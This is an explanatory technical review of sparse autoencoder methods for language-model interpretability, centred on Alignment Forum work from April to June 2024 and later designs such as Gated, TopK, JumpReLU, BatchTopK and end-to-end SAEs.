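# Sparse autoencoder methods on the Alignment Forum, April to June 2024

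## Sparse autoencoders in April 2024 and DeepMind's progress update

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts people can understand. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, brought SAEs to wide attention in October 2023. Between April and June 2024, several groups published changes to the method, most of them announced or discussed on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety. Understanding these changes requires knowing the original method and its known faults.

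### From neurons to dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In the MLP sublayers, which process each token's vector separately, each activation is the output of one neuron. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

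The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) using tiny networks and synthetic data. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can give each of many concepts its own direction. Two overlapping directions interfere only when both concepts are present at once, which seldom happens if each concept is rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives much the same account and adds that frequent or safety-critical concepts may need cleaner directions than rare ones.

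Anthropic's team tried to build models without superposition by forcing the neurons to fire sparsely, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give a calculation to show why. In their example, a single on-off neuron has to help predict which of four tokens comes next, and each token is indicated by a different feature of the text. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron.

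An SAE leaves the language model as it is and works on its recorded activations. For an activation vector x, the baseline version computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Df + b

The encoder matrix E turns x into a much longer list, f, and the ReLU function replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent (many of the papers write "feature"). The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by the activation of its latent. Those columns are directions in the model's activation space, and together they form the dictionary. The vectors b and e are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of this to minimise

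‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but this count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training, so the sum is used instead. The columns of D must also keep length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making f any sparser.

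Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One latent fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron detected Arabic script nearly as well.

### Measuring an SAE

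Two numbers dominate the literature of 2024. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so lower means sparser. Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's predictive performance survives when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

An SAE scores 100% if it reconstructs perfectly and 0% if it outputs only zeros. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), for example, splicing an SAE into GPT-2 XL raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeroing the same activations raised it above 10, so the SAE scored about 97.5%.

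The figure makes the SAE look better than it is. That SAE reconstructs the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Zeroing one MLP sublayer of a deep model usually does little harm, so the same increase in loss there would give a far worse score. For this reason, the DeepMind team plotted the plain change in loss for its larger models, and said it had yet to find a metric it was fully satisfied with. Bricken and colleagues, whose main dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, were also cautious. They expected a long tail of rare latents, with each further point of recovered loss requiring more of them.

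Increasing sparsity reduces fidelity. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 reports that, for a one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 cut L0 from about 100 to 39 to 20 and loss recovered from 98.3% to 96.4% to 91.4%. Methods are therefore compared by their whole curves of fidelity against sparsity. In this literature, a Pareto improvement is a method that reconstructs better at every level of sparsity compared.

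### Shrinkage and dead latents

Besides making the code sparse, the L1 penalty shrinks latent activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent, a target value of 1, and λ = 1. The SAE is trained to minimise (1 − f)² + f, where f is the latent's activation. The derivative, −2(1 − f) + 1, is zero at f = 1/2, which gives a loss of 3/4. A perfect reconstruction, at f = 1, gives a higher loss of 1. The shrinkage does not make the code any sparser, since one latent is active either way.

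This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, showed that in general, with the loss written as above, a latent whose true strength is g comes out at g − λ/2, and a latent weaker than λ/2 disappears. On Pythia-70m, a small open model, they found that reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the original vectors' length at every layer but the last. Freezing the encoder and retraining the decoder without the penalty closed about 24% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Most of the gap remained, so either shrinkage caused at most part of it, or a better decoder could not fully undo the shrinkage.

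Some latents die, meaning they stop firing on any input, which wastes capacity. The L1 penalty pushes a latent's activations down whenever it fires, and once the latent is off on every input, ReLU passes back no gradient that could revive it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 described the L1 penalty killing latents before they find a useful direction as "a constant struggle".

One of the two remedies in use for dead latents was resampling, which Bricken and colleagues did at four points in training. They found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and reset each one to point in the direction of an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. They made the new encoder weights small so that the revived latent would fire only weakly at first.

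Ghost grads, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 introduced, add a term to the loss instead. At each step, the SAE makes a second pass with only the dead latents, using an exponential in place of ReLU so that each has some output and gradient. The procedure scales their combined output to half the length of the current reconstruction error, measures the mismatch between the two, and rescales that mismatch to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss. The resulting gradient reactivates dead latents and moves them towards reconstructing what the live latents miss. Anthropic reported very few dead latents, often none, and performance at least equal to resampling at the same number of live latents.

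### DeepMind's update of 19 April 2024

The Google DeepMind team's update collected short write-ups that the team thought did not meet the bar for a paper. In its summary post, the team asked readers to treat them like ideas a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and expected to be wrong about some of them. Several are still sound experiments, and the one with the widest implications concerned the encoder.

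An SAE does two jobs at once. It learns a dictionary, and it learns a quick way of choosing coefficients for a new activation vector. Lewis Smith separated them by keeping the trained dictionary, discarding the encoder, and computing the coefficients afresh for each vector. The team called this inference-time optimisation. Finding the best combination of a given size exactly is NP-hard, so Smith used a known approximation, gradient pursuit, which runs as follows:

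1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the activation vector. What is left is the residual, r.
2. Find the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with r, and add it to the active set.
3. Move the coefficients of the whole active set along their gradient, which is just the inner products from step 2 restricted to that set. If c is the change this makes to the reconstruction, the best step length is (c·r)/(c·c).
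4. Set any negative coefficient to zero, and repeat until the number of steps reaches the target L0.

The simplest method in this family, matching pursuit, never changes a coefficient after setting it, which causes errors because dictionary directions overlap. Gradient pursuit keeps correcting earlier coefficients, using matrix multiplications that run well on GPUs.

Smith used gradient pursuit in place of the encoder to compare dictionaries on equal terms. On a one-layer model, he tested dictionaries trained with different L1 penalties at a range of sparsities. The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 did best, beating those from much sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit used only a few latents per token. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly. The less sparse SAE also did better in a cruder check, in which keeping only the 20 largest activations of an SAE trained at an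 L0 of around 100 gave better loss recovered than an SAE trained at an L0 of 20. The team saw similar results at other sites and in larger models. The results suggested training SAEs to be less sparse than interpretability seems to require, then reducing the number of active latents afterwards.

Gradient pursuit also recovered more loss than the SAEs' own encoders at equal L0. It is less clear how much this matters because, as the team pointed out, SAEs produce many tiny activations that contribute little but inflate L0, which biases the comparison against them. The two methods produced very similar strong activations, but their weak ones hardly matched at all. One commenter on the post guessed that the gain came from uninterpretable adjustments to weak activations. The team replied that gradient pursuit still did better than keeping the encoder's choice of latents and optimising only their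 weights, so it must be choosing different latents that are better, at least for reconstruction. The team also inspected a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference, but this is thin evidence that gradient pursuit's choices are as easy for people to interpret.

Elaborate search methods also faced an objection in principle. A language model cannot be running such a search to read its own activations, so the search might find structure the model has no access to. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately chosen a weak encoder for this reason. The objection applies less to DeepMind's version, because an ordinary SAE had learned the dictionary. Later work left the question open. O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat the encoder as trading some precision for speed, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments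 Visual Concepts* (2026) still notes that a standard encoder can miss better sparse codes.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan replicated Anthropic's ghost grads method and found that the original version typically did worse than resampling, across models from one layer up to Pythia-2.8B. Rajamanoharan differentiated the loss and found a likely cause. The procedure scales the combined output of all dead latents to a fixed size, so a lone dead latent receives a far larger push than one among thousands, though reviving it doesn't require a larger push. Multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead removes the imbalance, and with that change ghost grads roughly matched resampling. The team still kept resampling as its default.

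The repair was not used for long. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for March 2024 reported that several earlier interventions no longer helped after other changes to training. In April Anthropic described a new setup that used neither remedy and left fewer than 1% of latents dead. The setup let decoder columns take any length and multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its column. Anthropic thought this was the most important change, but still listed shrinkage as something to improve.

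Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tested whether latents could be useful for controlling a model. Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, to change what it writes. Earlier work had steered GPT-2 XL towards angry text by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". Conmy and Nanda passed the "Anger" activations through an SAE with 131,072 latents, most of them dead, and an L0 of about 60. The latent that fired most strongly clearly represented anger, though it made up only 16% of the total activation. They steered with that latent's direction alone, then measured how often the continuations contained words from a list of angry vocabulary and how much the steering damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. The single latent gave a better trade-off between angry output and damage than the original vector.

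The experiment with a wedding steering vector went worse. The original vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The SAE broke it into latents that were mostly interpretable but very low-level, such as one for the word "talk", one for plurals and several for blank spaces. A vector built from hand-picked latents that seemed sensible steered much worse than the original. Adding latents that were active on the negative sentence improved it drastically, but the team could not explain why. Removing two directions for blank spaces from the original vector made it steer better.

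Conmy and Nanda took these results as tentative evidence that SAEs find directions the model uses, not just clusters in the data. The anger result supports this, but anger is only one of the two concepts. The scoring was also crude, since the word list missed a continuation that began by calling the reader a fool. The same team's second update, in Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, is titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

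The toy-model studies failed, and the team published them to save others the effort. Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so Smith looked for small systems where they are known. The networks from *Toy Models of Superposition* were too easy. SAEs usually recovered the true directions without any treatment for dead latents, and performance changed sharply at the right dictionary size, which the team had never seen so clearly in a language model. Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into transformer weights, gives each variable its own dimension, so there is no superposition to undo. Squeezing the model into fewer dimensions tended to alter the program it ran. Smith's explanation is that superposition is worthwhile when two circuits (small subgraphs of a model, each behind one behaviour) rarely run at the same time. A Tracr model runs a single program on every input,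 so packing its variables together causes constant interference.

The remaining pieces were smaller. The team adopted only one of Anthropic's February recommendations for training, a change to an optimiser setting. Tom Lieberum had the language model Gemini Ultra write explanations of latents and then predict their activations from those explanations. It found a pattern in one latent that the team had missed, though they said they had looked for only 30 seconds. Lieberum warned that scores based on these predictions may favour latents that fire on a single token, so an SAE that learned more of them would look better than it is. János Kramár described software for reading and editing activations inside large models. The team released it that July.

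### The quarter's releases

In the update, DeepMind promised a paper on a new SAE architecture, which it published six days later. The releases that followed were only partly in competition. Nanda co-authored the update, the Gated SAE paper, the transcoder paper and the paper on attention layers, and several of the changes could be combined because they affect different parts of the method.

- **19 April 2024:** Google DeepMind's progress update.
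- **25 April:** Gated SAEs, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which separate the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of how strongly.
- **30 April:** transcoders, sparse substitutes for MLP sublayers, which Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, presented on the Alignment Forum. The full paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), followed on 17 June.
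- **May:** end-to-end SAEs, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained to preserve the language model's output.
- **June:** TopK SAEs, from OpenAI, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents and drop the L1 penalty.
- **June:** SAEs for the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

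## Gated and TopK autoencoders: two replacements for the L1 recipe

The two main SAE architectures of spring 2024 were designed to avoid the side effects of the L1 penalty. DeepMind's Gated SAE applies the penalty to only one part of the encoder, while OpenAI's TopK SAE, published on 6 June, does not use it.

### The gated encoder

An ordinary encoder does two jobs with one number. It detects whether a latent is active, and it estimates how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. In estimation, it only causes shrinkage. A Gated SAE therefore computes two numbers for each latent:

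g = G(x − b) + c

m = M(x − b) + e

The latent's activation is ReLU(m) if g is above zero, and zero otherwise. Only the sign of g affects the output.

Two full encoder matrices would make the SAE 50% larger, so the team tied them together. Each row of M is the matching row of G multiplied by a learned positive number, s. The gate and the magnitude then use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset, which adds two parameters per latent.

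Tying the weights also makes a Gated SAE equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold. For each latent, m = s(g − c) + e, so g is above zero exactly when m is above θ = e − sc. Values of m above θ pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. This activation function was already known as JumpReLU because its output jumps from 0 to θ at the threshold.

Training is harder, because an on-off gate has no useful gradient. The team's loss has three terms:

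‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of g but not to m. In the third, x̂′ is the reconstruction that a frozen copy of the decoder produces from ReLU(g) in place of the activations. Because the copy is frozen, this term trains the gate without pulling the dictionary towards shrunken values.

In the Alignment Forum thread under Rajamanoharan and colleagues' post, Sam Marks asked why the third term trains the gate to reconstruct when the gate only has to pick latents. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the gate would otherwise learn from the penalty alone, and the easiest way to minimise the penalty is to switch everything off. Marks accepted this but remained a little dissatisfied with optimising for something nobody especially wants. Rajamanoharan answered that L1 training was already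 known to teach encoders to detect latents reasonably well, though better auxiliary tasks might exist.

Another commenter, Jacob Drori, asked whether the step function was needed, since a learned rescaling of each latent might undo the shrinkage. Shah answered that shrinkage is only one of the biases L1 introduces. The step function uses the penalised numbers only to decide whether each latent is on or off, and m determines everything else.

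### How much the gate helped

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and baseline SAEs on GELU-1L (a one-layer model), Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they tested the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at several depths. The Gated SAE's third loss term requires a second pass through the decoder, which increases the compute per training step by up to 50%. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the baseline SAEs 50% more latents, usually 196,608 to the Gated SAEs' 131,072.

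Gated SAEs were a Pareto improvement over baseline SAEs for GELU-1L and at every site in Pythia-2.8B. In Gemma-7B, they outperformed the baseline at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites. At many sites, they needed about half the L0 for the same loss recovered.

Some of the Gemma baselines were weak, though. On the residual stream at layer 6, no baseline run kept even 40% of its latents alive, and at layer 27 none kept more than about 3%, so failed training may partly explain the gap at those sites. The team also conceded that pruning the baselines' many weak activations, which is easy to do, might close part of the gap. This fits its own finding from a week earlier. In the forum thread, Leo Gao of OpenAI complained that the loss recovered metric is too lenient, guessing that GPT-2 would "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss. Neel Nanda agreed that the metric was "pretty sketchy", but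 pointed out that it cannot change which of two SAEs ranks higher.

To check for shrinkage, the team measured reconstruction bias, γ. Dividing the reconstructions by γ minimizes their squared error, so an unbiased SAE has γ = 1. Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would be misleading, because a reconstruction that points slightly the wrong way has the lowest squared error when it is somewhat shorter than x. Gated SAEs scored close to 1, while baselines scored below 1 and fell further as λ rose. Marks found a mistake in the published formula, which the team corrected. The mistake has no effect when γ = 1, and the corrected plots showed the same pattern.

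Removing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. On GELU-1L, the team took a trained baseline SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the performance gap, so the Gated SAE must have learned better directions. The improvement is probably mostly in the encoder directions, because when the team replaced both encoders with gradient pursuit, the best gated dictionary beat the best baseline dictionary only marginally. The Gated SAE's performance fell when the team unfroze the decoder in the third loss term, and fell slightly when they gave the gate and the magnitude fully separate weights, despite the extra parameters.

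The team also tested whether people could understand the new latents as easily. Raters judged whether each of 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = .060). Gating therefore did no obvious harm to interpretability, but the result does not establish an improvement.

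The jump itself causes a problem for integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much an activation matters by adding up derivatives along a path from one value to another. Nanda pointed out in the thread that a sudden jump has no derivative to add, so the method leaves it out.

### TopK: choosing the number of latents directly

Gao had mentioned in the same thread that OpenAI was working on related ideas. Six weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) revived a design that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0 at k, so the main loss is just ‖x − x̂‖², with no λ to tune.

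A made-up example with five latents and two tokens shows how the activation functions differ. The first row gives the encoder's values before any activation function is applied.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder values | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, −0.4 | 1.5, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 1.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| ReLU, offset lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
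| Threshold at 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose that values of 0.2 or less are noise. ReLU keeps this noise. Lowering the offset removes it but also reduces every real activation by 0.5. A threshold removes the noise without changing the real activations. TopK also leaves the activations it keeps at full strength, but because it always keeps two latents, it drops a real one on the first token and keeps a false one on the second.

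Large dictionaries had another problem, which was that most of their latents could die. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own tests on GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and no countermeasures, up to 90% died. They used two remedies:

- **Initialisation.** The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially detects the same direction that it writes. Training can then move the two apart.
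- **An auxiliary loss, AuxK.** A latent counts as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. At each step, the dead latents with the largest values (typically 512 of them) try to reconstruct the error that the live latents left behind. The training loss includes their squared error with a small weight, typically 1/32.

AuxK resembles ghost grads and adds about 10% to training compute. With both remedies, only 7% of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's largest SAE were dead.

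That SAE decomposed GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network and was trained on 40 billion tokens. The team split it 512 ways across GPUs and wrote code that skips the zeros in the latent activations. Each text was only 64 tokens long, which the team thought might be too short to catch GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### The scaling law

With sparsity fixed in advance, Gao and colleagues could measure how reconstruction improves as the dictionary grows. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, they fitted this formula, in which n is the number of latents and the logarithms are natural:

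L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. The second term does not depend on n, so L cannot fall below it at any dictionary size.

At k = 32, ln k is about 3.47 and the floor is exp(−1.61), or 0.20. With 32,768 latents, ln n is 10.40 and the first term is exp(−1.29), or 0.28, for a total of about 0.47. With 16.8 million latents, ln n is 16.64, the first term drops to 0.10 and the total to about 0.30. Using 512 times as many latents therefore cuts the error by a little over a third. The 0.30 figure is a prediction, because OpenAI lacked the compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

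Each doubling of the dictionary size n cuts the reducible error by about 11% at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128. Larger dictionaries also need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n to the power 0.65. The law holds only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the activations.

Gao and colleagues did not expect the error to have a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that is very hard for a dictionary to capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

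### Gated against TopK

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using autoencoders with 32,768 latents. At a given L0, TopK's reconstructions were comparable to Gated's and better than those of ReLU or ProLU, a threshold design that Glen Taggart had posted at about the same time as the Gated SAE paper. TopK had a clearer lead when they put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much its predictions worsened, and they judged it the best overall. They were testing their own method, but they did sweep learning rates and penalties for the others.

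They also reached DeepMind's conclusion about shrinkage using a different test. They fixed which latents were active on each token and searched for better activation values. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, as the shrinkage account predicts, but showed no tendency to rise or fall in TopK SAEs. The improved values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so the choice of latents matters as well as their activation values.

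TopK's main weakness, listed in the table, is that it uses exactly k latents on every token. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this is probably suboptimal and that it would be better to fix only the average number. TopK SAEs also overfit to the k used in training, so reconstruction gets substantially worse if a user raises k well beyond that value. Training on two values of k at once fixed this but slightly reduced performance at the original k.

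### Learned thresholds and shared budgets

DeepMind replaced its Gated SAE design within three months. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024) kept the threshold but discarded the gate, the L1 penalty and the auxiliary term. Its JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θ for each latent and penalises L0 directly.

This should be impossible to train, since a tiny change in θ usually changes nothing on a given token. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a few tokens always lie close to the threshold. For a latent with decoder direction d, the derivative of the average loss is

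p(θ) × (average of 2θ d·(x − x̂), minus λ)

Here p(θ) is the density of tokens whose encoder value is exactly θ, and the average is over those tokens. Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on them. The first quantity in the brackets is the reconstruction error this adds, and λ is the penalty it removes, so the threshold rises when the latent's weakest activations reduce the error by less than λ on average. In practice the team estimates the derivative from tokens within a narrow window around θ. ProLU had used the same activation function, but with a cruder gradient and an L1 penalty.

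On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and matched or slightly beat TopK. Human raters found all three about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement".

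*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) repairs TopK instead. BatchTopK keeps the nk largest values across a batch of n tokens. In the example above, with k = 2, it would keep 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the four real activations. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. In a trained SAE, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

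BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability. They stressed that BatchTopK is convenient because a user can set the average L0 directly, while JumpReLU required a search over λ.

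Matryoshka SAEs change the loss and work with any of these activation functions. Their latents are ordered, and training requires the first few thousand, say, to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This is meant to protect general concepts from absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this fault with a latent for words starting with S, which may not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction.

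### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

The L1 SAE now serves mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues' survey of November 2026. For language models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, they find that JumpReLU and TopK are the most commonly reported designs. Both are used in large public collections, TopK in Llama Scope and JumpReLU in DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024). The Gated SAE is still among the survey's recommendations, particularly for residual streams and attention outputs.

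Above 10 billion parameters, the main open resources are the two Gemma Scope releases. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They reused parts of several earlier methods. The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, as in OpenAI's TopK SAEs. The sparsity penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target L0, so users can choose the sparsity, as with TopK. An extra penalty on latents that fire too often can eliminate those active on more than 10% of tokens. The training is also Matryoshka-style, which Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted when it announced the release that December.

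BatchTopK is common in smaller projects. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* provides BatchTopK SAEs with Matryoshka training for three Gemma models, and every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK with a fixed threshold after training. No single design has become standard, but the leading ones, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, have become similar. Both apply a threshold once trained, and both let the number of active latents vary from token to token.

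Further changes to the activation function seem to improve reconstruction only slightly. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a newer design that starts from a trained JumpReLU SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 20 to 80 active latents, its reconstruction error is within 2% of JumpReLU's, although it sometimes keeps many more latents alive. Gaps this small are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that two SAEs of the same design can learn substantially different latents from different random seeds, and that few comparisons between designs have rigorously accounted for this.

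Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes changing the input instead, by training SAEs on the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation. This leaves far fewer activations to read. A language model judge preferred these SAEs' latents 77% of the time over an ordinary SAE's for describing a turn, but they were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74% accuracy against 95%). McDougall and colleagues listed circuit analysis and debugging strange model behaviour among the work they hoped to see, and said they were "less excited" about fundamental research into new SAE architectures.

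## Training on the model's output, and testing whether latents are useful

Gated and TopK SAEs compute their latents in new ways, but they still learn by reconstructing activations. On 17 May 2024, Apollo Research questioned that goal in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024), which argued that a direction can greatly affect reconstruction error but hardly affect what the model does.

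Suppose activations vary by about 10 units along direction A, which later layers barely use, and by about 1 unit along direction B, which determines the next token. Leaving out A adds about 100 to an SAE's squared error, while leaving out B adds about 1. If there is room for only one more latent, an SAE trained on reconstruction will represent A.

A bigger dictionary may not solve this. It would if activations were built from a small, fixed set of concepts, because the SAE would eventually find them all. But Bricken and colleagues had observed feature splitting, in which a latent breaks up into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In the limit, every activation vector could have its own latent. A larger SAE can therefore devote its extra latents to distinctions that the model doesn't use.

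### Three training losses

Apollo's remedy was to insert the reconstruction into the language model, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and train the SAE on what comes out. The team compared three losses:

- **Local:** ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁
- **End-to-end:** KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖f‖₁
- **End-to-end plus downstream:** KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖f‖₁ + β × (average squared error at later layers)

The local loss is the standard one. In the other two, y is the model's normal probability distribution over next tokens, and ŷ is its distribution with the SAE inserted. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions p and q are. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only if they match. Training the SAE to match the whole distribution, instead of to predict the true next token, also rewards it for reproducing the model's mistakes.

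With the end-to-end loss, the later layers might produce the right output from the wrong intermediate activations, for instance because the SAE has learned a direction that triggers a transformation the model normally uses for something else. The downstream loss discourages this by also penalizing differences from the original activations at every later layer. It doesn't penalize poor reconstruction at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still drop directions that later layers don't use.

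### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiments used the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 46,080 latents. Braun and colleagues picked one SAE of each kind so that all three did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end plus downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Live latents | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |

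The downstream SAE increased the loss slightly less than the local one did, with about half as many active latents. Over L0 values from 50 to 300, both new kinds of SAE increased the loss by less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. The gains were similar in layers 2 and 10. The new SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but local SAEs did not noticeably improve when given twice the data or a larger dictionary.

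With the end-to-end SAE inserted, activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with the local SAE. With the downstream SAE, they were about as close to the originals as with the local SAE by the last few layers. Two local SAEs trained from different random seeds learned similar directions, as did two downstream SAEs, but two end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Many dictionaries can apparently produce the same output, so the output alone does not identify the directions the model uses.

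To check interpretability, the team had GPT-4 Turbo explain about 200 latents per SAE and GPT-3.5 Turbo predict their activations from the explanations. At similar L0, local and downstream SAEs did not differ in score. At similar loss, downstream latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6 (p = .0053 and p = .0005) but not at layer 10. The SAEs compared at similar loss differed in sparsity, which may explain some of the advantage.

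Researchers had been judging SAEs by the increase in loss, and training on something so close to that measure raises the problem of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues argued in reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This defends the choice of target, but the measure can no longer serve as an independent check. The pure end-to-end SAE, for example, scored well even though it changed the path the computation took.

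### Cheaper ways to use the output

Later work tried to get the benefit without the full cost. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss and changed how a TopK SAE picks its latents. Their Gradient SAE ranks each latent by

z(1 + β|d · ∇L|)

where z is the encoder's value, d is the latent's decoder direction and ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction loss. The product of z and |d · ∇L| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were off. A weakly active latent with a large effect can therefore beat a strongly active one with little effect.

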